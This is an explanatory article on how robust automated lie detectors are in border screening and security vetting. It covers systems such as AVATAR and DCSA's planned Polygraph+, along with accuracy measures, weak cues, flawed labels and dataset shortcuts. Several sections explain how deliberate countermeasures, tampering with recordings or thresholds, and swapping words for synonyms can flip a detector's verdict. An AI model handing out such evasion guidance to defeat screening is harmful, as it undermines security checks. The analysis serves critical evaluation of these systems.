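# Robustness of automated lie detectors in border screening and high-stakes interviews

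## What automated lie detectors are and where they are used

An automated lie detector is software that scores a person's words, face, voice or bodily signals for signs of deception. Border agencies, security-vetting services and police forces have tried or bought such systems, mostly to select people for a closer second interview. The systems descend from the polygraph, which records breathing, pulse, blood pressure and skin conductance during questioning. John Augustus Larson, a police officer with a doctorate in physiology, is usually credited with the first polygraph, in 1921, according to Undark's *Polygraphs Aren’t Very Accurate. Are There Better Options?* Examiners still work much as he did, asking neutral and charged questions, comparing the body's reactions and giving an opinion. In an automated lie detector, a statistical model does some or all of that interpretation.

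Whether an officer can rely on the result depends on the detector's accuracy and robustness. A detector is robust if its verdict stays the same when the input changes in ways that should not matter. For example, it should not classify a truthful traveller as deceptive because the microphone changed or the traveller used a synonym.

### From the question to the officer

*Field Tests of an AVATAR Interviewing System for Trusted Traveler Applicants*, by Nunamaker, Golob and colleagues, gives the fullest public account of the process. They put a kiosk called AVATAR (Automated Virtual Agent for Truth Assessments in Real-Time) in Nogales, Arizona, in the winter of 2011–12 and again in August 2012. US Customs and Border Protection interviews applicants there for SENTRI, a programme that gives pre-approved travellers faster passage across the Mexican border.

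An animated face on a screen interviewed the applicant in a private office, using a recorded voice to ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant had ever used other names. A speech recogniser searched each recorded answer for "yes", "no" or "repeat" to determine the next question. Another program computed features, which are numbers that summarise a recording, such as average pitch. It compared these with the applicant's own baseline rather than a population norm, so that general nervousness alone would not count against anyone. Large departures from the baseline counted as anomalies. An officer then saw the answers on a tablet, coloured green for normal, orange for one anomalous reading and red for more than one, and decided which topics to revisit.

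The Nogales software applied a rule about deviations, but most newer systems use a trained classifier instead. *The politics of deceptive borders* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2020) describes how developers build one. They cut recordings into short windows around each answer, turn each window into a list of features, label each list as deceptive or truthful, and fit a model that maps the features to the labels. The model then produces a score for each new person. Somebody has to choose the threshold above which a score becomes a flag, and that choice determines how many people officers will have to question again.

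At Nogales the officers made the final decisions, and the kiosk's output had no bearing on any application. The field notes suggest that the weakest step was the one from flag to human judgement. The officers had no formal training on the system, and one thought that "voice quality", a reason for a flag, meant how well the microphone had picked up the answer. The software flagged about a third of all answers as anomalous in the first trial and 39 percent in the second, and in one interview it flagged 16 of 21. Interviews averaged between 12 and 16 answers, so few applicants can have finished without a flag, which limited how useful the flags were to officers.

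### How to express the errors

Suppose 100 liars and 100 truth-tellers go through a detector that scores each person from 0 to 1. The figures below are invented and show the same detector at two thresholds.

| Threshold | Liars flagged (of 100) | Truth-tellers flagged (of 100) | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 80 | 10 | 80% | 10% | 85% |
| 0.4 | 90 | 30 | 90% | 30% | 80% |

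Sensitivity is the share of liars the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of truthful people it flags. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. At the higher threshold, the detector correctly classifies 80 liars and 90 truthful people, or 170 people out of 200, so its accuracy is 85%. Lowering the threshold flags ten more liars and twenty more truthful people.

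The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the detector ranks a random liar as more deceptive than a random truth-teller. It does not depend on the threshold. In this example, there are 10,000 possible pairs of one liar and one truth-teller. If the liar had the higher score in 8,800 of them, with no ties, the AUC would be 0.88. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Researchers like the AUC because it sums up a detector in one number, but an officer works at one threshold and cannot tell from the AUC how many honest travellers that threshold will stop.

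Accuracy can mislead because it depends on the proportion of liars among the people tested. Laboratory studies typically use an even split of liars and truth-tellers. If only 4 of 38 people are lying, a machine that clears everyone is 89 percent accurate.

### What the systems take as input

Some detectors analyse written statements or transcripts of speech. Declassified Pentagon slides obtained by Defense News describe one such model, for which the US Air Force gathered "deception-related" text. The Air Force trained an early version on material from Twitter and Reddit and on vocabulary sets such as WordNet. Farakh Zaman of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research said that this baseline training exposes the algorithms to slang and everyday vocabulary, and that a prototype would need further rigorous testing before use in the field.

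Other detectors film the face or the eyes. EyeDetect, a commercial product of the Utah company Converus, uses high-speed infrared cameras to record pupil dilation and eye movement while a person answers questions on a screen, and converts these measurements into a credibility score. By 2022 the Defense Intelligence Agency was testing it on personnel in specialised training, with mixed results, according to Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon’s vetting modernization*. The Pentagon's credibility-assessment centre later commissioned a government-owned scoring algorithm from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and planned a trial with questions relevant to the Texas–Mexico border. The EU-funded project iBorderCtrl scored the whole face, using 38 channels such as blinks and reddening.

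The best-known voice-based lie detector is the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer (CVSA), which NITV Federal Services sells to police forces. In an advertising feature, *Can a voice betray a lie?*, the company claims that the software detects tiny vibrations in the muscles of the voice box that change under the stress of lying. A trained examiner then interprets the charts. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik call the device's performance worse than chance, citing a 2007 study by Damphousse and colleagues in which it identified only 15 percent of deceptive subjects on average. A rate that low makes it of little use for screening, but showing that it is worse than chance also requires the false positive rate, because a device that flags 15 percent of both liars and truth-tellers performs exactly at chance.

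Bodily signals can be measured with sensors on the skin, as with the polygraph, or from a distance. Remote photoplethysmography (rPPG), for example, estimates a person's pulse from slight changes in skin colour in ordinary video. In 2023 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit picked two companies to build prototypes without contact sensors. Presage Technologies says it can measure heart and breathing rates with ordinary cameras, and Altec Research built a device that tracks head movement and the temperature and pore activity of facial skin.

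### AVATAR from 2011 to 2019

AVATAR was an attempt to combine several of these inputs. Jay Nunamaker led the work at a University of Arizona research centre funded by the Department of Homeland Security. In 2011 the sensors could track 400 to 500 cues from body movement, voice, pupils and gaze, according to Route Fifty's *Avatar screens border-crossers in Arizona* (2012), but the version at the time used 15 of them.

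The highest accuracy figure associated with the project comes from a small simulation. Elkins, Derrick and Gariup (2012), in *The Voice and Eye Gaze Behavior of an Imposter*, ran 37 border guards through a mock passport check with an on-screen interviewer. Their paper does not use the name AVATAR, but Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik identify the system as an early version of it. The organisers chose four guards who had expressed the most confidence in their ability to lie, gave them visas with a false date of birth, told them which details were false, and had them plan a pretend bombing. The other guards behaved normally.

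Elkins and colleagues then compared eight measurements of voice and eyes, and two of them separated the impostors from the rest. The impostors' voice quality fell further during the interview, and their eyes rested about twice as long on the date of birth. Pitch, loudness and pupil dilation showed no significant difference. A decision rule built on the two useful measurements caught all four impostors and wrongly flagged two other people, for a stated accuracy of 94.47 percent. (The analysis covers 38 people, and two errors in 38 make 94.74 percent, so the printed figure may be a slip.)

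Clearing everybody in the same group would have scored 89 percent, so the figure is less impressive than it looks. Elkins and colleagues also report no separate test group, so they judged the rule on the same people they had derived it from. The spread among the four impostors was larger than their average, so a single long stare could account for much of the difference in gaze. The experiment shows that a simple rule could describe these 38 people after the fact, but not how well the rule would work on other people.

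The Nogales trials did not test how well the kiosk detected deception, and Nunamaker and colleagues left the performance of its risk scores to later studies. The kiosk completed 258 interviews and scored only interviewees' voices, partly because the team had just six weeks to prepare. The EU border agency Frontex sponsored a field test of the kiosk at Bucharest's international airport from 9 to 13 December 2013. Eller College of Management's *BORDERS' Avatar on Duty in Bucharest Airport* (2013) describes a plan to interview arriving passengers and send summaries of their behaviour to border guards' tablets.

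By January 2017 the Canada Border Services Agency was also helping to test the system, according to Future Travel Experience's *Canada Border Services Agency testing lie detection avatar* (2017). In an experiment at an airport in Ottawa, 82 volunteers went through a mock customs interview of 17 questions, half of them carrying a package of pretend drugs. Eye tracking worked best, because the would-be smugglers avoided looking at a picture of drugs on the screen, according to San Diego State University's *Lie-detecting Kiosk Can Catch Deceptive Travelers* (2018). In the border-guard simulation, by contrast, the liars had looked longer at the incriminating item. Aaron Elkins, who worked on both studies, accepts that cues vary with the setting and told the university that "there is no Pinocchio’s nose". He proposes combining many measurements. But a model that has learned to treat long looks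 as a sign of deceit would misread the Ottawa smugglers' averted gaze as a sign of honesty, however many other sensors were used alongside it, unless someone retrained it for the new setting.

As of April 2018 no agency was using AVATAR in an official capacity, although Elkins described it as fully ready. That August the University of Arizona licensed it to a startup, Discern Science International, with Nunamaker as chief executive. *UA Licenses Deception-Detecting AVATAR to Startup* (Tumarkin, 2018), written for Tech Launch Arizona, the university's licensing office, gives its accuracy as 70 to 92 percent "depending on the application", compared with 54 percent for people, but names no study for either figure. *Deception Detection Tool Created by UA Regents Professor Profiled in Financial Times* (Eller College of Management, 2019) reports that a year later Discern and an unnamed partner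 in the aviation industry were testing prototypes and expected to start marketing within months. It is unclear what happened to the airport plan after that. An undated company list from Tech Launch Arizona gives Discern's status as active.

### Work under way in 2026

The largest known current programme belongs to the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which vets people who hold or seek security clearances. *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agency's 2027 budget request includes $30.3 million over five years for a project named Polygraph+ or Polygraph Next. The money would pay for "standoff sensing" (physical readings without an attached device), AI scoring, automated decision aids and data tools to refine the software. DCSA wants to use the results to vet staff and find insider threats. As of late September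 2026, Congress had not yet approved the request.

In July a Pentagon official told Defense News that the models are trained mainly on laboratory studies with volunteers, and called AI-based analysis "a force multiplier for our human investigators, not a replacement". A slide from May 2025 shows a setup much like the Nogales kiosk. An on-screen interviewer faces an applicant for a security clearance, a camera and microphone feed several large language models, and a human investigator watches and types in questions.

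DCSA has since said that its active research involves no generative AI, large language models, facial expression analysis or vocal analysis, though it would monitor such methods, according to a statement that Defense News reported in early October 2026. DCSA did not rule out AI that scores pulse or breathing, which is what the budget request describes, and it did not address the models that search written and spoken language for deceptive patterns. The agency declined to give more information when asked about the project's scope.

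SensAI Veritas (2026) announced a commercial checkpoint product, SensAI Gateway, on 5 November, and lists immigration and border control among its uses. By the company's account, an on-screen avatar or a text interface asks the questions while one standard camera detects responses of the autonomic nervous system, which governs functions such as heartbeat. The system then directs each person to routine clearance or further assessment, based on rules the customer sets. Officers keep final authority and log any override. A companion product, SensAI Helm, manages many checkpoints from one place. SensAI Veritas says that its indicators are not proof of deception and that using each person's own response pattern helps reduce demographic bias. Its announcement gives no error rates.

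The camera in SensAI Veritas's screening platform looks for changes in blood flow and heart rate variability, according to Biometric Update's *SensAI Veritas expands security screening platform with real-time risk analysis*. The article notes that stress and mental effort can also produce these changes, and it treats the method's reliability at borders as unproven. The company's slogan, "Autonomous Triage. Human Decision.", suggests that the software does the first sorting alone. If so, an officer may never examine a liar whom the software clears.

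### What can change a verdict

All these systems take a recording x and return a verdict f(x), either "flag" or "clear". The problem of robustness is that they may be vulnerable to an adversarial perturbation, which is a deliberate change d, within an allowed limit, such that f(x + d) differs from f(x).

The limit matters because anyone can change a verdict by submitting a different person's interview. For a sound or video file, the limit may be a cap on how much any single value can change, written ‖d‖ ≤ ε. For a written statement, the new version must usually keep the same meaning, and the plus sign then stands for swapping words rather than addition.

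How large d must be depends on the person's initial score and on how sharply the score changes when the recording is altered. If the threshold is 0.6, someone who scores 0.62 needs a drop of about 0.02 to be cleared, while someone who scores 0.95 needs a drop of about 0.35. Even the second person may need only a slight change to the recording if the score is very sensitive to that change.

Accidents can also change a lie detector's verdict. At Nogales, the speech recogniser sometimes registered background noise as an answer and often mistook "yes" for "no". When one woman quietly helped her husband with his English, the system recorded his answers as slow. Engineers can reduce such accidents with better microphones and quieter rooms.

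The person being examined may also deliberately try to change the signal, which is called a countermeasure. Nunamaker has argued that the number of cues protects AVATAR, because people can control perhaps two or three at a time, not all 15. That may hold for a system that uses all 15, but the rule from the border-guard simulation used two, and the Nogales version relied on the voice alone. An impostor who knew the simulation's rule could have tried not to look too long at one field of the visa.

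Tampering by someone else requires no skill from the traveller and may happen without their knowledge. A person with access to the recording could alter it before the software scores it. A person with access to the settings could move the threshold. This changes f but not x, so the definition above does not cover it, although a traveller sent to the second interview would notice no difference. If one console controls many checkpoints, a single altered rule could affect all of them.

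Noise shifts a lie detector's scores in a direction nobody chose, but a person who interferes deliberately pushes them towards the verdict they want and can try again if the first attempt fails. Accuracy measured on volunteers who do not know how the machine scores them therefore reflects some of the effect of noise, but does not account for deliberate interference.

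## What the detector measures and what it learns

The signals a detector records are only loosely connected to lying, and how far someone has to push a score to reverse a verdict depends on the strength of that connection. A camera or microphone picks up signs that may accompany a lie, such as a faster pulse, a longer pause or a vaguer answer. Psychologists have two main explanations for these signs. According to the arousal theory, liars fear being caught, and the fear affects the body. According to the cognitive theory, inventing a story and keeping it consistent takes mental effort, which slows answers down or leaves them short of detail.

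In both theories, lying causes a mental state that produces the signal, but truthful people can be in that state too. An honest traveller who is about to miss a connection is tense, and one who answers in a second language has to think about every sentence. A smuggler with a well-rehearsed story may be calm and fluent. Even a perfect pulse reading would therefore show only that someone was aroused. Readings from video are far from perfect because changes of light and head movements disrupt them.

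Developers of video-based systems often assume that liars show involuntary signs when enough is at stake, an idea psychologists call the leakage hypothesis. In *Identity Unbiased Deception Detection by 2D-to-3D Face Reconstruction*, Ngô, Wang and colleagues start from this hypothesis but acknowledge that studies of facial cues often contradict each other. They also cite research in which only a few people showed micro-expressions (very brief, involuntary facial movements) when lying.

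### How much liars and truth-tellers differ

Researchers measure the strength of a cue by its effect size, which is the difference between the average liar and the average truth-teller divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individuals within each group). An effect size of 0 means the cue carries no information.

The best-known review of behavioural cues is *Cues to Deception* (2003) by DePaulo, Lindsay and colleagues. According to the summary by Lin, Ma and colleagues (2025) in *SVC 2025*, liars on average gave fewer details, corrected themselves less often and sounded more tense. They also pressed their lips together and repeated words more often. The differences were larger among people with a strong motive to succeed. But the median effect size across the 88 cues with enough data was only 0.10. With a cue that weak, about 54 percent of liars would show more of it than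 the average truth-teller, compared with 50 percent for a cue that carries no information.

Verbal cues do somewhat better. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, collected results from earlier reviews and converted effect sizes into the accuracy a judge could reach with equal numbers of true and false statements. Missing values in the table come from the same conversion, applied in both directions.

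| What the judge or software uses | Effect size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A typical behavioural cue (2003 review) | 0.10 | 52% |
| Single word-count cues from dictionary software | 0.26 | 55.2% |
| The presence of details that someone could check | 0.49 | 59.7% |
| Several cues combined (theoretical estimate) | 0.93 | 67.9% |
| Manual scoring of a statement's content | 1.05 | 70% |
| Interviews designed to make lying harder work | 1.11 | 71% |

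The result in the last row depends as much on the interviewer as on the scoring, because standard interviews reached only 56 percent. A kiosk that asks yes-or-no questions gives a liar little to invent and collects few words to analyse.

The US National Research Council reviewed the physiological evidence in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). It found 57 studies good enough to use, nearly all about a specific incident, such as a theft. The median AUC was 0.86 in laboratory studies and 0.89 in the few field studies. The council concluded that such tests separate liars from truth-tellers well above chance but well below perfection when the people examined are untrained in countermeasures. It thought these estimates were almost certainly too high for real investigations, and it expected screening to be less accurate still, because questions about a whole career or general loyalty are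 vaguer than questions about one theft. The council also found that the bodily responses a polygraph records are not unique to deception, and that people can control some of them.

Automated lie detectors that use cameras to measure pulse and breathing don't need the polygraph's straps and may remove some of the examiner's subjectivity. But they still rely on an indirect link between a racing heart and lying, as polygraphs have since 1921.

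### The case for combining weak cues

Developers can fairly reply that the alternative, an officer's unaided judgement, is poor. Across many studies, people correctly classify about 54 percent of statements. Ngô and colleagues report that people identify 47 percent of lies and 61 percent of truths, so they tend to believe what they hear. Studies disagree on whether training helps. Ngô and colleagues cite some in which professionals reached 67 percent when the stakes were high, while Loconte and colleagues cite others in which professionals did little better than chance.

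Software can also combine many cues that are too weak to use alone. If the cues are independent, their combined effect size is the square root of the sum of their squared effect sizes. Ten independent cues with an effect size of 0.26 each give √(10 × 0.26²) = 0.82, enough for 66 percent accuracy. It would take 27 such cues to reach 75 percent.

But real cues overlap. A nervous person speaks at a higher pitch, hesitates and has a fast pulse, so a detector that records all three has partly measured the same nervousness three times. Suppose that every pair of cues has a correlation of 0.1. Then k equally strong cues provide as much information as k / (1 + 0.1(k − 1)) independent ones, which stays below ten however many cues the developer adds. Combined accuracy would level off at 66 percent. These figures are illustrative, and a good model may find stronger cues. But they show why the number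 of cues, which AVATAR's developers cited as 400 to 500, is a poor guide to accuracy.

The strongest evidence in the developers' favor comes from text. Loconte and colleagues searched 25 years of research and recorded 6,136 models from 289 reports. They pooled results for 3,653 of these models, tested on 97 datasets, and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4 percent with equal numbers of true and false statements (95 percent confidence interval 71.2 to 77.4), about 20 percentage points better than people. The interval describes only the uncertainty in the average, and individual models varied a great deal around it. Loconte and colleagues could not run the usual statistical tests for publication bias, but they included preprints and every model in each report, even the unsuccessful ones.

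In *Detecting Deception Through Linguistic Cues*, Loconte, Battaglini and Pietrini found a similar pattern when they compared human judges and two models on the same 62 interviews, 32 genuine and 30 deceptive. Lay judges were right 54.7 percent of the time and experts 59.4 percent. A model that used measures of mental effort and of how closely a story resembled a real memory reached 69.4 percent, and one that used automatically extracted language features reached 77.3 percent. With only 62 interviews, though, the gap between the two models is about five verdicts.

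The advantage over people has not grown much with better technology. In the meta-analysis, representing text with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that encode meaning, added 1.5 percentage points over older word-based measures. Transformer models, the kind of neural network behind modern language software, did 3.5 points better than classical statistical models. Large language models, which researchers mostly prompted without further training, did 1.2 points worse. Loconte and colleagues infer a ceiling of 70 to 75 percent for current research methods. The studies they cover run only to the end of 2025, and just 12 of the reports tested large language models, so the ceiling may not hold for newer models trained on better data, although even those cannot recover information that a statement does not contain.

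The average is also a poor guide to a border interview. About 42 percent of the reports dealt with fake reviews, and 82 percent used English. Predicted accuracy was 62 percent for data from in-person experiments, 18.5 points lower than for data from online experiments, although the in-person estimate is very imprecise (45 to 76 percent). Loconte and colleagues suggest that online studies do better because they supply more training examples. A border agency would have plenty of recordings but would know who had lied in only a few of them.

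### How little margin weak cues leave

Accuracy of 75 percent sounds like a comfortable distance from chance, but it leaves most people close to the threshold. A simple model shows how close. Let the scores of truth-tellers follow a normal, bell-shaped curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let the scores of liars follow a curve of the same shape with a mean of d. (The letter d is the usual symbol for an effect size and here describes the whole detector; earlier it stood for a change to a recording.)

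With equal numbers of liars and truth-tellers, the best threshold lies where the curves cross, at d/2. The detector catches a liar whose score is above d/2, which happens with probability Φ(d/2), where Φ(z) is the share of a normal curve that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. By symmetry, it clears a truth-teller with the same probability. The best possible accuracy is therefore

accuracy = Φ(d/2).

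An accuracy of 75 percent requires d/2 = 0.67, so d = 1.35. The average liar scores 1.35 and the threshold is at 0.67, so a fall of only 0.67 standard deviations takes that liar to the threshold. If every liar's score fell by that much, the detector would catch half of them. If every liar's score fell by 1.35, the two curves would coincide and sensitivity would drop to 25 percent, the same rate at which the detector flags honest people.

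The next table shows how the margin grows with accuracy. The last column gives the share of liars the detector still catches after all their scores fall by 0.67 standard deviations.

| Accuracy before the shift | d | Average liar's distance from the threshold | Sensitivity after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.25 | 0.13 | 29% |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.25 | 34% |
| 75% | 1.35 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 90% | 2.56 | 1.28 | 73% |
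| 99% | 4.65 | 2.33 | 95% |

A shift that ruins a detector with 75 percent accuracy would barely affect one with 99 percent accuracy. The polygraph does only slightly better than the text models on this measure. If its scores follow the same curves, the council's median laboratory AUC of 0.86 corresponds to d = 1.53 and an accuracy of 78 percent.

The average truth-teller is also only 0.67 standard deviations below the threshold. Anything that raised all truthful scores by that amount, such as a crowded hall or a badly placed camera, would increase the false positive rate from 25 to 50 percent.

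The calculation is approximate, because real scores rarely follow two tidy curves and an attack rarely shifts everyone's score equally. The margin is also in units of the score, so it does not show how much a person would have to reword a statement or change their behaviour to produce a given shift. Measuring that requires an experiment on the particular detector.

### What the labels mean

Training recordings should be labeled using ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of whether a statement was true, but this is hard to get. In a laboratory, an experimenter can show someone a video, ask for a false account of it and check every detail, but the participant has little to lose. In a real investigation, the stakes are high, but often nobody knows for certain who lied.

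The table lists the main public video datasets, with counts from Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *SVC 2026*.

| Dataset | Setting | Speakers | Deceptive clips | Truthful clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-life Trial | Courtroom | 56 | 61 | 60 |
| Bag-of-Lies | Laboratory | 35 | 162 | 163 |
| MU3D | Laboratory | 80 | 160 | 160 |
| Box of Lies | US television game | 26 | 862 | 187 |
| DOLOS | UK television game show | 213 | 899 | 776 |

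None of these datasets was filmed at a border. In Bag-of-Lies, participants described pictures and chose when to lie. In MU3D, they described people they liked or disliked, sometimes pretending to feel the opposite. Both television programmes reward entertaining lies, and the speakers are mostly performers used to a camera.

The courtroom clips have the highest stakes and the least certain labels. The creators labelled them by the outcome of the trial (guilty, not guilty or later exonerated). A verdict records whether the court thought a person had committed a crime, not whether a given 28-second statement was false. A guilty defendant may truthfully describe where they grew up, and an innocent one may lie about an affair. If the jury convicted the wrong person, a truthful denial is labelled as a lie in the training data.

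Random label errors make a detector look worse than it is. If a fraction e of the labels in a test are wrong and the detector's true accuracy is a, its measured accuracy will be a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e. A detector with a true accuracy of 80 percent would score 74 percent on a test with one wrong label in ten.

Systematic labeling errors are more dangerous than random ones because they can make a detector look more accurate. Suppose jurors tend to convict defendants who seem cold. A model trained on verdicts could learn to flag coldness and score well against other verdicts without learning to detect lies. Similarly, a model trained on annotators' judgments of which statements sound deceptive learns to reproduce the judgments of people whose accuracy is around 54 percent.

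Such labels are common. Only 36 of the 289 text reports (12 percent) used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify, according to Loconte and colleagues. Another 38 percent told participants to lie or be honest but could not check what they said, and 26 percent inferred the labels from indirect evidence. Compared with fully verifiable data, unverified instructions raised predicted accuracy by 5.7 percentage points, while plausible indirect evidence such as verdicts lowered it by 5.2 points.

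Nearly two-thirds of the reports also studied outright fabrication. Lies outside the laboratory are more often a false detail in a true account. A courier may give a real name, hotel and return date, and lie only about the suitcase. A model trained on invented stories has few examples of such lies to learn from.

### Learning who is speaking

A model uses whatever separates the two labels in its training data, whether or not it has to do with lying. In the courtroom clips, a few of the 56 speakers appear many times. If all clips of one defendant are labelled "deceptive", a model can learn to recognise that defendant's face. Researchers often split the clips at random or hold out one clip at a time, which hides the problem. Other clips of the same speaker remain in the training set, so a model that recognises the speaker labels the held-out clip correctly. This is called identity leakage.

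To measure the effect of identity leakage, Ngô and colleagues retested a published method that analyses facial movement with two standard classifiers. Its developers had reported accuracies of 71 and 74 percent, but on people absent from the training data the classifiers scored 50 and 56 percent. The better one caught only 40 percent of the deceptive clips. Identity leakage may not explain the whole drop, because Ngô and colleagues also removed five unusable clips, cut out the faces of bystanders and balanced the training data, any of which could have changed the result.

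One detector is designed to avoid the shortcut of recognizing the speaker. It builds a three-dimensional model of the face from the video, separates the features that identify a person (bone structure and skin) from expression and head movement, and uses only expression and movement to detect deception. It reached 68 percent on unfamiliar speakers.

The detector's 68 percent accuracy is hardly impressive, because guessing from gender alone would have been almost as accurate. Ngô and colleagues report results separately for men and women, which imply that about 44 of the 70 clips of women were deceptive, but only about 12 of the 46 clips of men. A rule that called every woman a liar and every man honest would have been right on about 78 of the 116 clips, or 67 percent. The detector did not simply follow that rule, since by the same arithmetic it flagged about a third of the men's clips and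 cleared about a third of the women's. But it could still have relied partly on gender, because holding out individual speakers does not remove clues that many speakers share.

The team also filmed 312 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum, many of them children, describing one picture they had seen and one they had not. Everyone told one truth and one lie under the same lighting, so identity and gender could not help distinguish lies from truths. No automatic method exceeded 55 percent accuracy, and human judges reached 51.6 percent. On the Dutch recordings, Ngô and colleagues' detector flagged 65 percent of the lies, but its overall accuracy of 52 percent implies that it also flagged about 61 percent of the truths. These results suggest that detectors do little better than chance without shortcuts such as identity and gender, though they may understate what is possible with frightened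 suspects, because the museum visitors risked nothing by lying.

Models trained on text can also learn shortcuts. A quarter of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed used the same collections of hotel reviews, whose genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and fake ones from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. A model can do well on these collections by distinguishing travellers from paid writers. A border-screening model could similarly learn to recognise an accent or a nationality that happened to be common among the liars in its training data.

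### Tests on unfamiliar people and settings

A cross-domain test exposes many of these shortcuts because it uses people and settings that were absent from the training data. Loconte and colleagues found that researchers had tested only 24 percent of text models on an independent dataset, where accuracy was on average 4.7 percentage points lower than in tests within one dataset. Individual drops can be much larger. Loconte and colleagues cite work in which models trained to spot insincere opinions fell to chance on false statements about intentions, and border officers ask travellers what they intend to do.

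For video and sound, the best public evidence comes from two competitions run by SVC, a workshop series on subtle visual signals. In 2025 the organisers offered Real-life Trial, Bag-of-Lies and MU3D as training data and received results from 21 teams. Lin and colleagues report that the winner's accuracy in the final stage was 62.4 percent. The published decimals are consistent with a test of 599 clips, of which the winner would have classified 374 correctly.

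The organisers ranked teams by accuracy but also reported F1, which combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged clips that are deceptive. F1 equals 2TP / (2TP + errors), where TP is the number of deceptive clips the system flags and errors is the total number of missed lies and false alarms. Correctly cleared clips do not count towards F1, so a system cannot earn a high score by clearing nearly everyone.

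In 2025 the winner's F1 was 43.9 percent. The runner-up had an F1 of 57.0 percent and an accuracy of 60.4 percent. The scores imply that the winner correctly flagged 88 clips and the runner-up 157. The winner detected little more than half as many lies but ranked first on accuracy because it raised fewer false alarms. A border agency might well prefer either system, but the accuracy ranking does not show this trade-off.

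In 2026 the gap between the two measures was far wider. Zhu and colleagues report that the winner reached 71.35 percent accuracy and an F1 of 63.9 percent, while the runner-up reached 57.62 percent accuracy and an F1 of only 7.69 percent. The runner-up therefore made about 424 errors per 1,000 clips, and with that many errors, an F1 of 7.69 percent means it correctly flagged only about 18 deceptive clips.

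The number of deceptive clips in the test is unknown, but the scores imply that it was between 254 and 442 per 1,000. The winner correctly flagged 254, which sets the minimum. The runner-up correctly flagged 18 and made 424 errors, so the maximum is 442, if every error was a missed lie. The runner-up therefore caught between 4 and 7 percent of the lies. Labeling every clip truthful would have scored at least 55.8 percent, so the runner-up beat that policy by at most 1.8 percentage points and may have done worse.

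Zhu and colleagues define the F1 in terms of deceptive clips, but they code truthful clips as 1, and common scoring software computes F1 for the class coded as 1. If the software did so here, the runner-up had the opposite fault, flagging most clips as deceptive and correctly clearing only 18 in a thousand. In either case, it gave the same label to at least 79 percent of the clips.

The winning system in 2026 converted measurements of facial movement and emotion into written descriptions, such as a muscle being "clearly active", and passed them to a large language model. The model wrote an analysis and produced scores for mental effort, conflicting emotions and suppressed emotion. Psychologists propose that lying causes these states, which then produce its outward signs. Honest people can be in the same states, so the system can still mistake them for liars.

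The 2025 and 2026 tests differed, so the rise from 62.4 to 71.35 percent does not measure a year's progress. In 2025 the organisers tested the first stage on Box of Lies, in which 82 percent of the clips are deceptive, so a program that flagged every clip as deceptive would have scored 82 percent. In 2026 they moved Box of Lies to the training data and tested the first stage on 382 clips from DOLOS, which has more speakers and a more even balance of truths and lies.

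The headline results come from the second stage, where the comparison is even harder. Lin, Mai and colleagues (2025), the runners-up in the first competition, say in *Multi-source Multimodal Progressive Domain Adaption for Audio-Visual Deception Detection* that the 2025 clips came from the test portions of DOLOS and another dataset, MDPE. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor SVC's website names the second-stage test set for 2026.

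The same paper shows that the second stage in 2025 was easier than the term "cross-domain" suggests. The team trained on other clips from DOLOS and MDPE, the same collections as the test clips, and used the unlabelled test clips to adapt its model. Without that adaptation, its baseline model scored between 51 and 55 percent, close to guessing, despite the shared collections.

When the team plotted the sound features of clips from different datasets, the datasets formed almost completely separate clusters. A model can therefore use sound to identify a clip's dataset. In the 2026 training data, a model could have labelled 82 percent of the Box of Lies clips correctly just by recognising the studio where they were filmed.

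## How rewording a statement changes the verdict

A text-based lie detector relies only on wording, which people can revise as often as they like before they hand in a written statement. Two experiments have measured the effect of rewriting lies to read like the truth, and one of them also tested rewriting true statements to read like lies.

### How a rewritten lie comes to score as true

Both experiments used Hippocorpus, a collection of short autobiographical stories. *Imagined versus Remembered Stories* (2022) describes how researchers gathered it. Paid online workers wrote about a memorable event from the previous three to six months and summarised it in one to three sentences. Other workers received only a summary and wrote a story as if the event had happened to them. Deception researchers treat the remembered stories as truthful and the imagined ones as deceptive.

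As with other trained classifiers, the developer turns each story into features and fits a model to the labels. In the simplest text detectors, the features are counts of words and short phrases, known as n-grams, and the model gives each count a weight. Both experiments held back 505 of 5,047 stories for testing, of which 243 were true and 262 were invented.

Suppose three words in a false statement each add a weight to its deception score s, and the detector converts the score to a probability with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). It flags any statement above 50 percent. The weights are invented.

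| Version of the statement | Score s | Probability of deception | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.8 | 86% | Flag |
| First word replaced by a synonym | −0.5 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.5 | 62% | Flag |
| Second word replaced as well | −0.5 − 0.3 + 0.4 = −0.4 | 40% | Clear |

Replacing two words with synonyms can reverse the detector's verdict, even though the statement is still false. This happens because the detector judges a statement by which words were more common in invented stories, without access to the facts.

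A fine-tuned language model is a network that has already learned from a very large amount of text and that the developer then adjusts on the labelled stories. It takes account of word order and context, so no word has a fixed weight. But it also produces a score that is compared with a threshold, so a rewrite that moves the score across the threshold reverses the verdict.

### What counts as a small change

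Researchers disagree about whether a complete rewrite is a fair test of robustness. Adversarial perturbations were first studied in image recognition, where an attacker can alter pixels too slightly for anyone to see. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) also requires that people cannot easily notice changes to text, but notes that this is harder to ensure with words. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) distinguishes two versions of the standard, one requiring that a change be hard to see, like a swapped letter, and the other allowing visible changes that keep the meaning intact.

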